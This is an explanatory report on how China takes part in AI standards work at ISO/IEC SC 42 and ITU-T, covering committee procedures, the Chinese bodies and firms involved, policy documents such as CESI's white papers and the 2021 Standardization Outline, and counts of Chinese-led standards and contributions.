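# China's role in international AI standards at ISO/IEC and the ITU

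## How are international AI standards made, and who acts for China?

International AI standards are voluntary technical documents that cover vocabulary, data quality, testing, risk management and particular uses such as facial recognition. Much of the work takes place in two bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. ITU-T is the standardization sector of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose members are states, though companies and universities also take part. China is active in both, and its government treats standards as a tool of industrial policy, most openly in the National Standardization Development Outline of 2021. The influence China gains from this activity depends a good deal on the rules for who may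 propose a text and who can stop it.

### Committee standards and market standards

A technical standard is a shared specification or procedure. It allows a phone from one maker to join another company's network, or two laboratories to compare accuracy figures for a classifier knowing that they measured the same thing. (SC 42 has a document on exactly that, ISO/IEC TS 4213, on assessing the performance of machine-learning classifiers.)

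*Strategic technology competition revisited*, a study of China's AI standards policy by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, distinguishes between standards set by markets, committees and governments. In a market, firms compete until one design has most of the users and becomes a de facto standard, even if no official text records it. In a committee, interested parties negotiate a document that others may use or ignore. A government can impose a standard by law. In practice the routes mix, since a committee's standard may succeed only once the market adopts it. SC 42 and ITU-T produce committee standards, and neither can compel anyone to follow them.

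### Why voluntary documents matter

International standards get some of their force from trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives them a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note at the start of their Directives, the rulebook for their committees. WTO members are to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country whose regulation departs from an international standard may have to defend it against a charge of protectionism.

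Governments can also make a voluntary standard binding. Legislators refer to standards in statutes, and public buyers write them into tenders, so suppliers must comply to win the contract. National members of ISO and IEC may republish an international standard as a national one, which gives it another way into domestic rules.

Patent income is another motive. If complying with a standard requires a patented invention, the patent holder can charge everyone who complies. According to Zhu and colleagues, such fees are a substantial share of revenue for some telecommunications firms. ISO and IEC allow patented material in a standard only in exceptional cases and for technical reasons. The proposer must then ask the patent holder to declare that it will license the patent worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The parties negotiate the price outside the standards bodies. ITU-T shares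 a common patent policy with ISO and IEC, and ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024) has an annex on applying it. The patent motive is probably weaker in much of SC 42's work than in telecommunications, because a company can follow a vocabulary or a risk-management guide without licensing anything.

China learned a hard lesson about international standards well before AI. In 2003, its government planned to require every wireless device sold in the country to include WAPI, a security protocol that a Chinese standards group had developed as an alternative to the one in Wi-Fi. Officials cited the danger of foreign surveillance through US-led standards. The United States and others called the plan a trade barrier, and the dispute nearly became a WTO case. Beijing backed down in 2004. Wi-Fi became the usual standard in China too, although Zhu and colleagues note that WAPI remains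 mandatory in more sensitive institutions such as government departments.

Following earlier scholarship, they attribute the failure to timing. A government can influence which standard wins while several designs are still competing, but Wi-Fi was already becoming dominant, and even a market of China's size could not reverse that. China also submitted WAPI to ISO/IEC as an international standard, but the national bodies voted it down in 2006.

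### From proposal to published standard in ISO/IEC

SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology. JTC 1 had its own supplement to the Directives until 5 October 2026, when a single rulebook replaced it, as ISO (2026) had announced in May. Each country's national body casts one vote. A national body that joins a committee as a participating member must vote, while an observer may attend and comment.

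A national body typically proposes a project, although the committee's secretariat and certain outside organizations may also do so. ISO/IEC expect the proposer to supply a first draft, or at least an outline, and to nominate a project leader. The participating members then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must be in favour, and at least five of the members who voted yes must name experts to work on the text (four in a committee with 16 or fewer participating members). A country therefore normally cannot start a project with only its own experts.

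A working group writes the draft. Countries nominate its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity, and the group works by consensus under a convenor. The committee then circulates the draft for comment for at least eight weeks. The chair judges whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but if it fails, it may record the objection and carry on, so a sustained objection is not a veto.

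The draft then goes to a 12-week vote open to all national bodies, including those that never joined the committee. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and no votes without technical comments are not counted. Suppose 30 participating members and ten other national bodies vote, with China casting one of the 40 votes. At least 20 of the 30 participating members must vote yes, and no more than ten of the 40 bodies may vote no. If the group then makes technical changes, the revised text normally goes to another vote; if not, the draft goes straight to publication.

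A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although an International Standard can get an extension of up to a year. A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time may publish a Technical Specification, an intermediate document, while it works towards agreement on a full standard.

### From contribution to Recommendation in ITU-T

ITU-T has a much lower threshold for submitting a proposal. Governments, companies and universities that belong to it can submit contributions to its study groups. A contribution can be almost anything, including a new draft, a correction to a definition or a comment on someone else's idea. Each study group divides its field into standing topics called Questions, each led by a rapporteur. If the group agrees to develop a proposal, it opens a work item. ITU-T's records then list the editors, who maintain the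 text, and often the organizations that back it, called supporting members. Further contributions shape the draft until the group considers it mature.

ITU-T approves most texts through a fast route, the Alternative Approval Process. The study group consents to the draft, ITU-T posts it for a four-week "last call", and it becomes a Recommendation if nobody sends a substantive comment. ITU-T uses a slower process for texts with regulatory or policy implications, and consults the member states on them. Most Recommendations therefore pass without a country-by-country ballot like those at ISO and IEC.

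Work items are rarely rejected outright. Exovera's *A New “Great Game”?* (2022), a study for the US standards agency NIST by a subsidiary of an American defence contractor, examined 2,766 work items from 2017 to 2022 and found two with the status "not approved". Not all the others succeeded, since study groups discontinued some and carried others over. Because outright rejection is so rare, the most important decisions come early, when a group chooses whether to open a work item and what to do with the contributions to it.

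### Scarce posts and unlimited ones

Counts of Chinese activity in these bodies combine two very different kinds of role. Some roles are open to anyone who attends, while others require a country to be chosen over others or at least give it a place that nobody else can have.

| Role | Body | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee chair | ISO/IEC | One per committee, for nine years at most |
| Secretariat | ISO/IEC | One national body per committee |
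| Convenor | ISO/IEC | One per working group, on renewable three-year terms |
| Project leader | ISO/IEC | One per project, plus one optional project editor |
| Study group chair | ITU-T | One per study group |
| Study group vice-chair | ITU-T | Often five or more per study group |
| Rapporteur and associate rapporteur | ITU-T | A few per Question, with less competition than for chairs |
| Editor or co-editor | ITU-T | None |
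| Supporting member | ITU-T | None |
| Contribution | ITU-T | None |

For the two top posts in SC 42, ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the secretariat and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

ISO/IEC require chairs, secretariats, convenors, project leaders and project editors to act "in a purely international capacity", so they may not use their posts to push a national position. The chair also has no vote. They do have some discretion, however. The chair decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition and, after a ballot, how the draft should proceed. The project leader manages the development of the text and usually leads the discussion of it. Although these posts are scarce, they are not always contested. Under the new rules, a committee must call for candidates before it appoints a convenor, but ISO explains that the committee needs no ballot if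 only one candidate comes forward.

It is hard to say which level matters most. Exovera left for future research whether editors and rapporteurs have more influence than chairs and secretariats. A rise in contributions or supporting members is evidence of effort, because it does not require another country to give anything up, while a new convenorship is evidence that a committee accepted the candidate.

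### Who acts for China

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is China's national body in ISO and IEC, so it casts the country's vote in both. Since 2018 it has been part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the ministry whose budget covers the membership fees. Exovera found that SAC also uses reporting forms to ask Chinese standards experts how many ISO and IEC chairs they hold, how many international standards they have led and how many of the expected votes they have cast.

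A different ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), represents the government at ITU-T. MIIT also has a channel into ISO/IEC through its institutes. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the national committee that follows SC 42. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank active in ITU-T, founded an AI industry alliance that brings officials and technology companies together. According to Zhu and colleagues, this arrangement produced the first national standard on face-recognition data, which the authorities drafted with SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision, all of which sell recognition technology.

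Companies do much of the work. The state-owned telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are prominent in ITU-T, as are the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business are prominent in the domestic AI committee. iFlytek, a large AI firm specialising in speech recognition, also has an interest in the field.

Sources disagree about whether these companies speak for the state or for themselves. Exovera describes a system that the state leads and the Communist Party ultimately controls, though through a complicated set of departments with overlapping responsibilities. Zhu and colleagues think Western accounts exaggerate the state's power. Of the 38 Chinese policy documents they coded, 18 call for a larger role for firms and markets, and they point out that developers of generative AI do not generally share the authorities' interest in policing content.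 But policy documents record intentions, and a government that tells firms to take the lead is still directing them. The two accounts are closer than they look, but under either one, an engineer's nationality does not show whose interests a particular draft serves.

### How the mirror committee feeds SC 42

A mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, links these organizations to SC 42. It follows the international committee's work and prepares China's positions, and CESI provides its secretariat. The mirror committee has working groups on subjects such as trustworthy AI, AI chips, and models and algorithms. Chinese specialists (more than 100 by late 2025) also register as experts in SC 42. A domestic group can therefore prepare proposals or comments for SC 42, and its members can bring unfinished international drafts back to China.

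SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) gives an example of the overlap between Chinese and international standards work. SESEC, a project funded by the European Commission and the European standards organizations, keeps an expert in China to follow such work. The Chinese committee's meetings in December 2025 drew over 400 people from government, industry and academia. Its trustworthy AI group spent most of its time on a proposed national standard for managing the risks of generative AI. China was already leading an international project on the same topic, ISO/IEC TS 25568, in SC 42. The main drafters of the national proposal, who came from Alibaba Cloud, also contributed to the international text and based their proposal on its framework.

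However, they did not intend to adopt the international standard. The Alibaba Cloud expert told the meeting that its technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China, and that the changes would be too large to count even as a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard quickly, before the international one if necessary.

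## What do China's AI white papers and China Standards 2035 call for?

The hurry at that December 2025 meeting goes back to at least January 2018, when CESI published an *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, three months before SC 42 held its first plenary in Beijing. CESI (2018) argued that China and the rest of the world were "basically on the same starting line" in AI standards. It said China could take a commanding position in the field if it moved quickly, but might lose the chance if it hesitated.

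More documents followed on AI and on standards in general, and they differ in authority. CESI's white papers are advice from a research institute, which is why the 2018 paper could serve only as a general reference, according to SESEC. Government departments issued the AI standards guidelines of 2020 and 2024. The National Standardization Development Outline of 2021 ranks highest because it comes from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet.

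### The 2018 white paper

CESI compiled the paper under SAC's guidance. More than 30 academic and industry organizations contributed, according to *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (Ding, 2018), a partial translation. The contributors wrote that China had made breakthroughs in speech and image recognition but was well behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips. They also complained that the industry's giants were building closed ecosystems around their own deep-learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. Common standards would let users move their data and make monopolies less likely.

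DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), an essay by Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, adds other motives, including patent royalties and public trust, since a badly tested robot or recognition system could turn people against the technology. Chinese officials had also long resented their country's absence when others wrote the rules of the internet. They spoke of winning a "right to speak", a recurring phrase in Chinese documents on standards that means roughly a recognised voice in setting the rules.

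CESI proposed six groups of standards:

- foundations, such as terminology, reference architecture, data and testing
- platforms and support, such as cloud computing and AI chips
- key technologies, such as machine learning, speech and computer vision
- products and services, such as robots and vehicles
- applications in particular industries
- safety and ethics, which CESI drew alongside the other five because it applied to all of them

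The paper also lists 31 standards that China urgently needed, and this list is a better guide to priorities than the diagram. Eight of the 31 concern speech technology, including one on how to evaluate smart speakers. Only one, on technical requirements for monitoring security threats, falls under safety, and none is about ethics.

In Ding's translation, the discussion of safety, ethics and privacy is much fuller than that list suggests. CESI and its contributors wrote that designers may be unable to predict what an AI system will do once it runs without further instructions. They noted that nuclear technology needs costly infrastructure, whereas anyone with the skills can build an AI product, and its spread is hard to track. They proposed making sure that a system's design goals agree with the interests and morals of most people, and settling in advance what developers, manufacturers and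 users are each liable for.

They proposed two main ethical principles: AI should serve human welfare, and someone should be answerable for what it does. The second requires that people can find out how and why a system reached a decision. In one of their examples, a university trains an admissions algorithm on past decisions. If the earlier admissions staff discriminated against women, the algorithm may repeat the bias and make it worse.

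The passage on privacy is perhaps the most surprising in a government-sponsored paper. The paper argued that consent is a weak protection because AI can infer private facts from public data, or learn about one person from the behaviour of friends and relatives. It called for rules on collecting and using data that would apply whether or not the person had consented. It also warned that government departments and their staff might misuse personal data. However, the paper only made recommendations and put no limits on any agency.

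CESI said much less about international bodies. It wanted Chinese companies, universities and research institutes to pool their resources and take part in drafting international standards to strengthen China's voice. In the chapter on safety, it also said China should promote universal regulatory principles and standards. It set no target for the number of posts or proposals.

### From advice to policy, 2019 to 2021

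TC260, the national committee for information security standards, which is separate from the committee that mirrors SC 42, also produced a white paper on AI security. SESEC (2020) reported that the paper was released on 27 December 2019 and counted 29 companies and institutions among its compilers, including CESI, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, deals mainly with the security of AI itself. It reviews the main threats and existing rules in China and abroad, then proposes a framework for AI security standards. The framework partly filled the gap in CESI's list of urgent work.

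In July 2020 the government turned CESI's general idea into policy when SAC, MIIT, the cyberspace regulator, the planning commission and the science ministry jointly issued guidelines for a national AI standards system. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020, translated by CSET) set modest near-term goals of settling the overall design and finishing preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021.

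CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) came out a year later and was built around these guidelines. It has eight groups of standards, up from six in the 2018 edition. The most telling addition covers basic software and hardware, meaning chips, system software and development frameworks. CESI noted that Chinese developers still relied heavily on foreign frameworks, and that two American ones, TensorFlow and PyTorch, dominated the field. Its first priority for the near future was therefore a standard that would let a deep-learning framework run on many kinds of chip, as a basis for making Chinese hardware and software work together. American export controls have since made that aim more pressing.

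For the new edition, CESI also took its model of an AI system's life cycle from SC 42's draft of ISO/IEC 22989, which covers AI concepts and terminology, and its account of machine learning from ISO/IEC 23053. So at this stage China was adopting international AI concepts as well as trying to shape them. The more than 50 contributors included the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and IBM, as well as Huawei, Tencent and Hikvision.

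AGORA's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization 2021* (2021), an English copy of that chapter, shows that the recommendations had become more ambitious. CESI now wanted support for Chinese experts to become secretaries and convenors in international committees. It also wanted China to create de facto standards, which a company can set without winning a vote if it gets others to use its software. CESI called such standards an "assassin's mace" in industrial competition, a Chinese expression for a decisive weapon, and proposed creating them through open-source communities, large infrastructure projects, testing and product certification.

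There is no clear sign of a later edition. CESI has continued to report on the subject in other forms, and in July 2025 it presented its *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) in Beijing, with sections on global trends, China's own efforts and next steps. The current official framework is in the ministries' 2024 guidelines.

### What China Standards 2035 was

China Standards 2035 was a research project that began in 2018 and closed in January 2020. Western writers often treat it as a published strategy, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as one that China released in 2018, but no plan seems ever to have appeared under that name. The project's work fed into the National Standardization Development Outline, which the Party and the State Council published in October 2021. The Outline is therefore the text to examine for China's official intentions.

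It covers far more than AI. In the translation by CSET (2021), the Outline extends to agriculture, services, health, the environment and almost every other part of the economy. Its main aims for 2025 were:

- the government and the market should be equal sources of standards, where the government had previously dominated
- more than half of research projects on key and applied technologies should include work on standards
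- a national standard should take less than 18 months on average to write
- China should convert more than 85% of international standards into national ones

For 2035, the Outline sets aims without numbers. It calls for a system that the market drives and the government guides, with companies doing most of the work and with standards compatible with those of other countries. These aims are much less dramatic than the project's reputation. The Outline also calls for standards to become more international and for closer cooperation abroad, but its best-known figure, 85%, measures how much China adopts from other countries, so China could reach it without an international committee approving any Chinese proposals.

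Zhu and colleagues, following an earlier analysis by other scholars, think the 85% figure "lacks meaning" because officials can easily manipulate what counts as alignment. It is also unclear what the 85% is a percentage of. They describe the target as aligning 85% of China's domestic standards with international ones, whereas CSET's translation uses the phrase "conversion rate of international standards". The two measures could give very different results. Suppose a field has 100 international standards and China has 1,000 national ones, 85 of which are conversions of international standards. China has then converted 85% of the international standards, but only 8.5% of its national standards match an international text.

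The conversion rate also depends on what counts as a conversion, because a country can adopt an international standard word for word or with changes. For example, the 2018 white paper lists ten parts of ISO/IEC 19794, on formats for exchanging fingerprints, face images and similar biometric data, that China had adopted by then. Two were identical adoptions and eight were modified. Counting all ten as converted gives a rate of 100%, while counting only the identical ones gives 20%. The target still shows that the leadership wanted to move closer to international standards, as Zhu and colleagues accept, but it is a poor measure of whether China did so.

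### The targets for 2026

The government replaced its 2020 guidelines for AI standards in June 2024. MIIT issued the new ones with the cyberspace regulator, the planning commission and SAC, while the science ministry was no longer listed as an issuer. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) has seven groups of standards. One covers the use of AI in manufacturing, from research and design to marketing, and another covers safety and governance. Large models, AI agents and AI-powered robots (embodied AI) now have their own headings under key technologies.

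These guidelines called for China, by 2026, to write more than 50 new national and industry standards, get over 1,000 companies to promote and apply AI standards, and take part in drafting at least 20 international ones. The international target is easy to meet, because taking part could mean leading a project or just sending an expert to comment on someone else's draft. SAMR has since claimed a total of 78 international AI standards.

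MIIT's vice minister, Xin Guobin, told a press conference in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). This figure does not prove that China has met its domestic target of 50 new standards, because it is a running total, with no starting date and no definition of "key". CESI had already counted 215 AI standards in 2021 by including those still in preparation or only planned. China has probably passed 50 new standards by now, given how busy its committees have been.

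The number of standards published is also a poor measure of their use. Companies could ignore 50 new standards, while a single standard could be widely used if every public buyer required it in tenders. The aim of involving 1,000 companies suggests that the ministries saw this problem, but officials can also count promotion work without checking whether any product has changed.

### How the state rewards standards work

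Officials use similar counts to judge people and organizations, notably in the SAC reporting forms that Exovera found. The forms give experts a reason to seek a convenorship or start a new project, and less reason to spend two years improving another country's draft. They also help SAC check whether its experts carry out routine duties such as voting, which any national body would want to know.

Local governments also subsidize standards work. Beijing's Chaoyang district, for example, offered up to 30,000 RMB in 2022, or about $4,500 at the time. This would hardly influence Huawei, since keeping an engineer on an international project for up to three years costs far more. It might matter to a small firm or university group deciding whether to submit a proposal, and critics complain that such subsidies encourage weak proposals. The state also gives prizes, and Zhu and colleagues mention financial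 rewards for companies that make distinguished contributions to standards.

Training is a slower way to spread Chinese standards. One plan is to build training bases for international standards specialists in Qingdao and Shenzhen, and a base for standards conferences in Hangzhou. Another is to hold courses and exchanges with countries in Asia and Africa, and to send Chinese advisers to help them build their own standards systems. The hope is that engineers who learn with Chinese standards will go on to use them.

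### Firms, open source and the Global South

To see what the government wants overall, Zhu and colleagues searched a legal database at Peking University for policies on AI standardization, up to October 2024, and found five. They followed the references in those five to other relevant Chinese policies, and so on, until they had 38. They read these in Chinese and recorded which aims and tools each one mentioned.

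| Aim or tool | Documents mentioning it (of 38) |
| --- | --- |
| Aim: make Chinese standards international | 19 |
| Aim: give firms and markets a larger role | 18 |
| Aim: strengthen China's capacity to set standards | 6 |
| Aim: support a green transition | 3 |
| Tool: the Belt and Road Initiative | 11 |
| Tool: training specialists | 7 |
| Tool: platforms for testing standards | 7 |
| Tool: patents and other intellectual property | 6 |
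| Tool: links between industry, universities and research institutes | 5 |
| Tool: publicity | 4 |

The Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad, ranks first among the tools. This is part of the evidence for the study's main argument, that China is moving from state-led standards towards ones that firms develop, often through open-source software, and is looking for users in the Global South.

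The table is better evidence of which themes recur in official language than of how much money or effort goes into each, because a passing mention counts the same as a whole chapter. The sample grew by following references, so it includes broad industrial plans in which AI standards are a small item. Half the documents do not mention making Chinese standards international.

Their case for the shift towards firms rests largely on how China organizes AI at home. In 2017 the government chose Baidu to build Apollo, a national open platform for self-driving vehicles. Baidu got access to public test sites, and in return it had to share software and data with other developers. More than 240 universities have used its resources, and over 30 self-driving companies have leaders who once worked on Apollo. Baidu later led the drafting of China's first two standards for automated buses, through a government-backed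 industry alliance. People trained on Baidu's tools thus formed a ready market for standards that Baidu helped to write. Baidu did the technical work, but the state had picked it for the job, so "firm-led" here doesn't mean that any company could have won the role in an open market.

Open source extends the same approach abroad. If developers in other countries build on free Chinese models and tools, Chinese formats and methods may spread without a committee's approval, much as CESI had proposed in 2021. Zhu and colleagues also see open source as a response to American pressure. Export controls have limited Chinese firms' access to advanced chips, and bans on their products in the United States and parts of Europe have closed markets where they might have set de facto standards. Free software is harder to keep out of those markets. The study's evidence that this is working is mostly anecdotal,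 though. A popular model does not by itself become a standard, because its users can switch to another unless they depend on its interfaces.

The Chinese government put both ideas into its Action Plan for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance, a 13-point programme published in July 2025. As Zhu and colleagues summarize it, the plan promises cross-border open-source communities and easier access to AI for poorer countries. On standards, it supports dialogue between national standards bodies and work through the existing international organizations. So the government still supports committees such as SC 42 rather than relying on the market alone.

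It is uncertain how many countries will take up the offer. China has signed many agreements on standards with Belt and Road countries, but Zhu and colleagues report that these have had little practical effect so far. Chinese lenders have sometimes made loans conditional on the use of Chinese technical standards, which puts more pressure on countries to adopt them than an agreement to cooperate does. India belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies with China, but it has its own technology policy and limits its dealings with Chinese suppliers.

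Other countries are also unlikely to adopt some Chinese AI standards. The national standard on security for generative AI services requires training data and output to respect the state's "socialist core values", a list of 12 official principles. Zhu and colleagues say China may lack the will or the ability to promote it internationally. A foreign company would have to follow the standard to sell in China, but would have little reason to adopt it in its home market.

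## How much of the AI work at ISO/IEC and the ITU does China lead?

China has led about a tenth of the documents that SC 42 has published, and it takes part in well over half of the AI work at ITU-T. These figures measure different things, because any ITU-T member can add its name to a project, whereas an SC 42 project has one leader. Chinese officials give a much larger total of 78 international AI standards, which includes unfinished documents and work from committees other than SC 42.

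### Posts and experts in SC 42

SC 42 held its first plenary in Beijing in April 2018, but its chair and secretariat are American. In 2022, Exovera found a Chinese editor on five of the committee's 32 work items, or 16%, and one of the five also had an American editor. The count of five may be one too high, because it includes ISO/IEC TR 24372, which had already been published in December 2021. iFlytek was developing all the projects that had only Chinese editors. Exovera concluded that China was not particularly influential in ISO's work on AI.

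China has gained ground in SC 42 since 2022, when it ran one working group, WG 5, on computational approaches to AI. At that time, Wo Chang of NIST, the US standards agency, convened WG 2, on data. By December 2025, according to SESEC, Chinese experts convened both groups, and a Chinese expert was also secretary of WG 5. China therefore convened at least two of SC 42's own five working groups.

The number of Chinese experts is also growing. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) counted 106 registered in SC 42 in July 2025, including 23 recruited in 2024. In November 2026, SAMR gave a figure of 155 for SC 42 and nearly 400 for all AI work in ISO and IEC, according to *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026), a report for Chinese state television. The actual increase in SC 42 may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the Chinese term for the later figure counts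 registrations, so someone who joins three working groups may be counted three times.

China has made similar gains across ISO as a whole. Exovera found that China held 51 committee secretariats in December 2012 and 76 in July 2022, while the American total fell from 119 to 92. Chinese convenorships tripled from 75 to 226 between 2012 and 2021. The United States still had 421, down from 534.

### The documents that China leads

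By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more, according to SESEC. The six are the five projects that Exovera found in 2022 and a later one, TR 17903.

| Document | Subject | Type | Status, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TR 24372 | Overview of computational approaches to AI | Technical Report | Published 2021 |
| TS 4213 | Measuring the performance of classifiers | Technical Specification | Published 2022 |
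| 5259-4 | Process for managing data quality in machine learning | International Standard | Published 2024 |
| 5392 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | International Standard | Published 2024 |
| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical Specification | Published 2024 |
| TR 17903 | Overview of computing devices for machine learning | Technical Report | Published 2024 |
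| 4213 | Measuring classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | International Standard | In progress |
| 25623 | Framework for describing machine-learning models | International Standard | In progress |
| 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | International Standard | In progress |
| TS 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | Technical Specification | In progress |
| TS 42112 | Making model training more efficient | Technical Specification | In progress |

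Only two of the six published documents are full International Standards. ISO/IEC 5259-4 describes a process for checking and improving the data an organization uses for machine learning. ISO/IEC 5392 sets out the roles, activities and components of systems that store and use structured knowledge, such as a graph of facts about a company's products.

Developers can also apply the two Technical Specifications. TS 8200 covers how a person or another system can take control of an automated AI system, including what the controller needs to observe and how the handover works. TS 4213 covers how to test classifiers, and the new version would extend it to other tasks and make it a full standard. The two Technical Reports each survey a field and set no requirements.

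None of the 11 is among SC 42's most widely used standards, such as ISO/IEC 22989 (terminology), ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management) and ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management systems). Companies can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, so it probably affects far more of them than a reference architecture for knowledge engineering does.

ISO credited SC 42 with 58 standards in mid-2026. China's six published documents equal about 10% of that total. The percentage is approximate because ISO counts only standards that contribute to the United Nations' development goals, which may leave some out.

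China's share also depends on whether one counts older work on big data, which SC 42 took over from another group in 2017. Exovera, relying partly on a CESI white paper, credits China with leading ISO/IEC 20546, a vocabulary published in 2019, and the five-part 20547 series. SESEC's list includes neither. If ISO's 58 documents include the vocabulary and the four parts of the series that SC 42 took over, China's share rises to 11 documents, or 19%.

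### How TS 25568 relates to China's own standard

Work on TS 25568 began on 12 February 2025, according to *Information technology*, the project entry from DIN, the German national body. China leads the project in WG 3, on trustworthiness, so this role doesn't depend on its convenorships in WG 2 and WG 5. The draft covers where the risks of generative AI come from, who faces them over a system's life cycle, and how to analyse and control them. SAMR's examples of such risks are deepfakes and model "poisoning", which means corrupting a model, for instance by tampering with its training data.

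SC 42 took nearly 15 months from the start of the project to produce a committee draft. ISS's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, the Serbian standards body's entry for the project, dates the committee draft stage to 8 May 2026. The text may still change a good deal. SAMR calls the project the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI, which is a narrower claim than having the first finished standard.

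Alibaba Cloud experts are drafting a national standard on the same subject as TS 25568. The draft uses the same framework but will probably not count as an adoption of the international document, even though China leads the international project.

Chinese committees had already done something similar in GB/T 46347, a national standard of October 2025. It takes its description of the risk-management process from ISO/IEC 23894 but adds its own method for grading risks and scoring an organization's ability to manage them. SESEC says the Chinese standard is neither an adoption nor a modified version of the international text. However, China has adopted SC 42's standards on terminology and management systems, perhaps because definitions and general procedures are easier to transfer than detailed rules on risk.

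One likely reason for separate texts is that China's standards have to fit Chinese law. For example, China has published three national standards on large language models to support its regulations on synthetic content and generative AI services. An international committee has no reason to write its documents around those regulations, so a foreign company that follows TS 25568 may still have more to do to meet the Chinese standard.

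In July 2025, the mirror committee's plans included turning Chinese standards into international ones and promoting its AI benchmarks abroad. With TS 25568, however, the international project came first and the national drafters copied its framework. This shows that Chinese experts can use SC 42 to develop ideas for domestic use as well as to export them. By December 2025, the domestic programme included 344 national and sector standards, published or planned, compared with the 11 Chinese-led documents in SC 42.

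### Contributions and supporters in ITU-T

The best data on ITU-T come from Exovera's 2022 study, which Congress had told NIST to commission. Exovera took membership figures from archived copies of the ITU's website, counted contributions by the country of their sponsors, and checked the records of 2,766 work items from 2017 to 2022 for Chinese supporting members.

The method has several limits. The ITU assigns a company to the country where it is headquartered, so Futurewei, Huawei's US subsidiary, counts as American. Only paying members can read the contributions, so Exovera could count them but not tell which ones had changed a standard. ITU-T also removes the names of editors and supporters from finished Recommendations. Exovera had too many work items to classify every editor by hand, so its overall count covers only supporting members.

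| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions | 2012 | 29% |
| Contributions | 2021 | 53% |
| All work items, by supporting member | 2017–2022 | 23% |
| Work items that list any supporting member | 2017–2022 | 65% |
| Questions with a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur | 2017–2021 | 69% |
| Study group chairs | 2017–2021 | 2 of 11 |
| AI work items with a Chinese editor or supporting member | 2017–2020 | 19 of 28 |
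| AI work items with a Chinese editor | 2022–2024 | 11 of 19 |

China's share of contributions stayed between about 32% and 37% from 2013 to 2018, then climbed to 53% in three years. The number of contributions with a Chinese sponsor rose from 448 in 2012 to 1,055 in 2021. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that contributions without a Chinese sponsor fell from roughly 1,110 to 920, so China's share grew partly because others submitted less. The American share was around 10% for most of the period.

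China also had many more members submitting documents. Its ITU-T membership rose from 15 organizations in 2012 to 95 in July 2022, when the United States had 83. Much of the recent growth came from universities and associate members, which pay lower fees.

The two percentages for work items differ because they have different denominators. Chinese organizations supported 646 of all 2,766 items, which is 23%. But 1,774 items, or 64%, list no supporter, and the same 646 are 65% of the 992 that do. The higher figure describes ITU-T as a whole only if the items that list no supporter are similar to the others. They may not be, since a group with few Chinese members might also be less likely to list supporters.

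Exovera also estimated that a work item's chance of having Chinese support rose from 60% in January 2017 to 78% in January 2022. These estimates must also leave out the items with no listed supporters, because the figure for all items is far lower.

A few large organizations account for most of this support. Exovera found eight that had each backed more than 100 work items:

| Supporting member | Country | Work items supported |
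| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | China | 274 |
| China Unicom | China | 248 |
| China Telecom | China | 204 |
| China Mobile | China | 189 |
| ZTE | China | 189 |
| ETRI, a research institute | South Korea | 185 |
| MIIT | China | 131 |
| CICT, a state-owned telecoms group | China | 109 |

The seven Chinese organizations appear 1,344 times in total, but China supported only 646 items, so the organizations often backed the same ones. Adding their individual totals would make China's activity look about twice as large as it was.

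Which country leads can depend on the measure. On one ITU-T Question about 5G transport networks, China submitted 374 contributions and the United States 134. China was also ahead on work items with a supporting member, by 25 to 12. But the people responsible for the texts were more often American. Of the 70 work items, 31 had American editors and 14 had Chinese ones, and both rapporteurs were American.

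### AI standards in ITU-T

ITU-T opened its first AI work items in the 2017–2020 period, and Chinese editors or supporters took part in 19 of the 28 (68%). In the next period, Exovera found 19 AI items, of which 11 (58%) had a Chinese editor. The second count leaves out projects with Chinese supporters but no Chinese editor, so the lower share does not show a decline.

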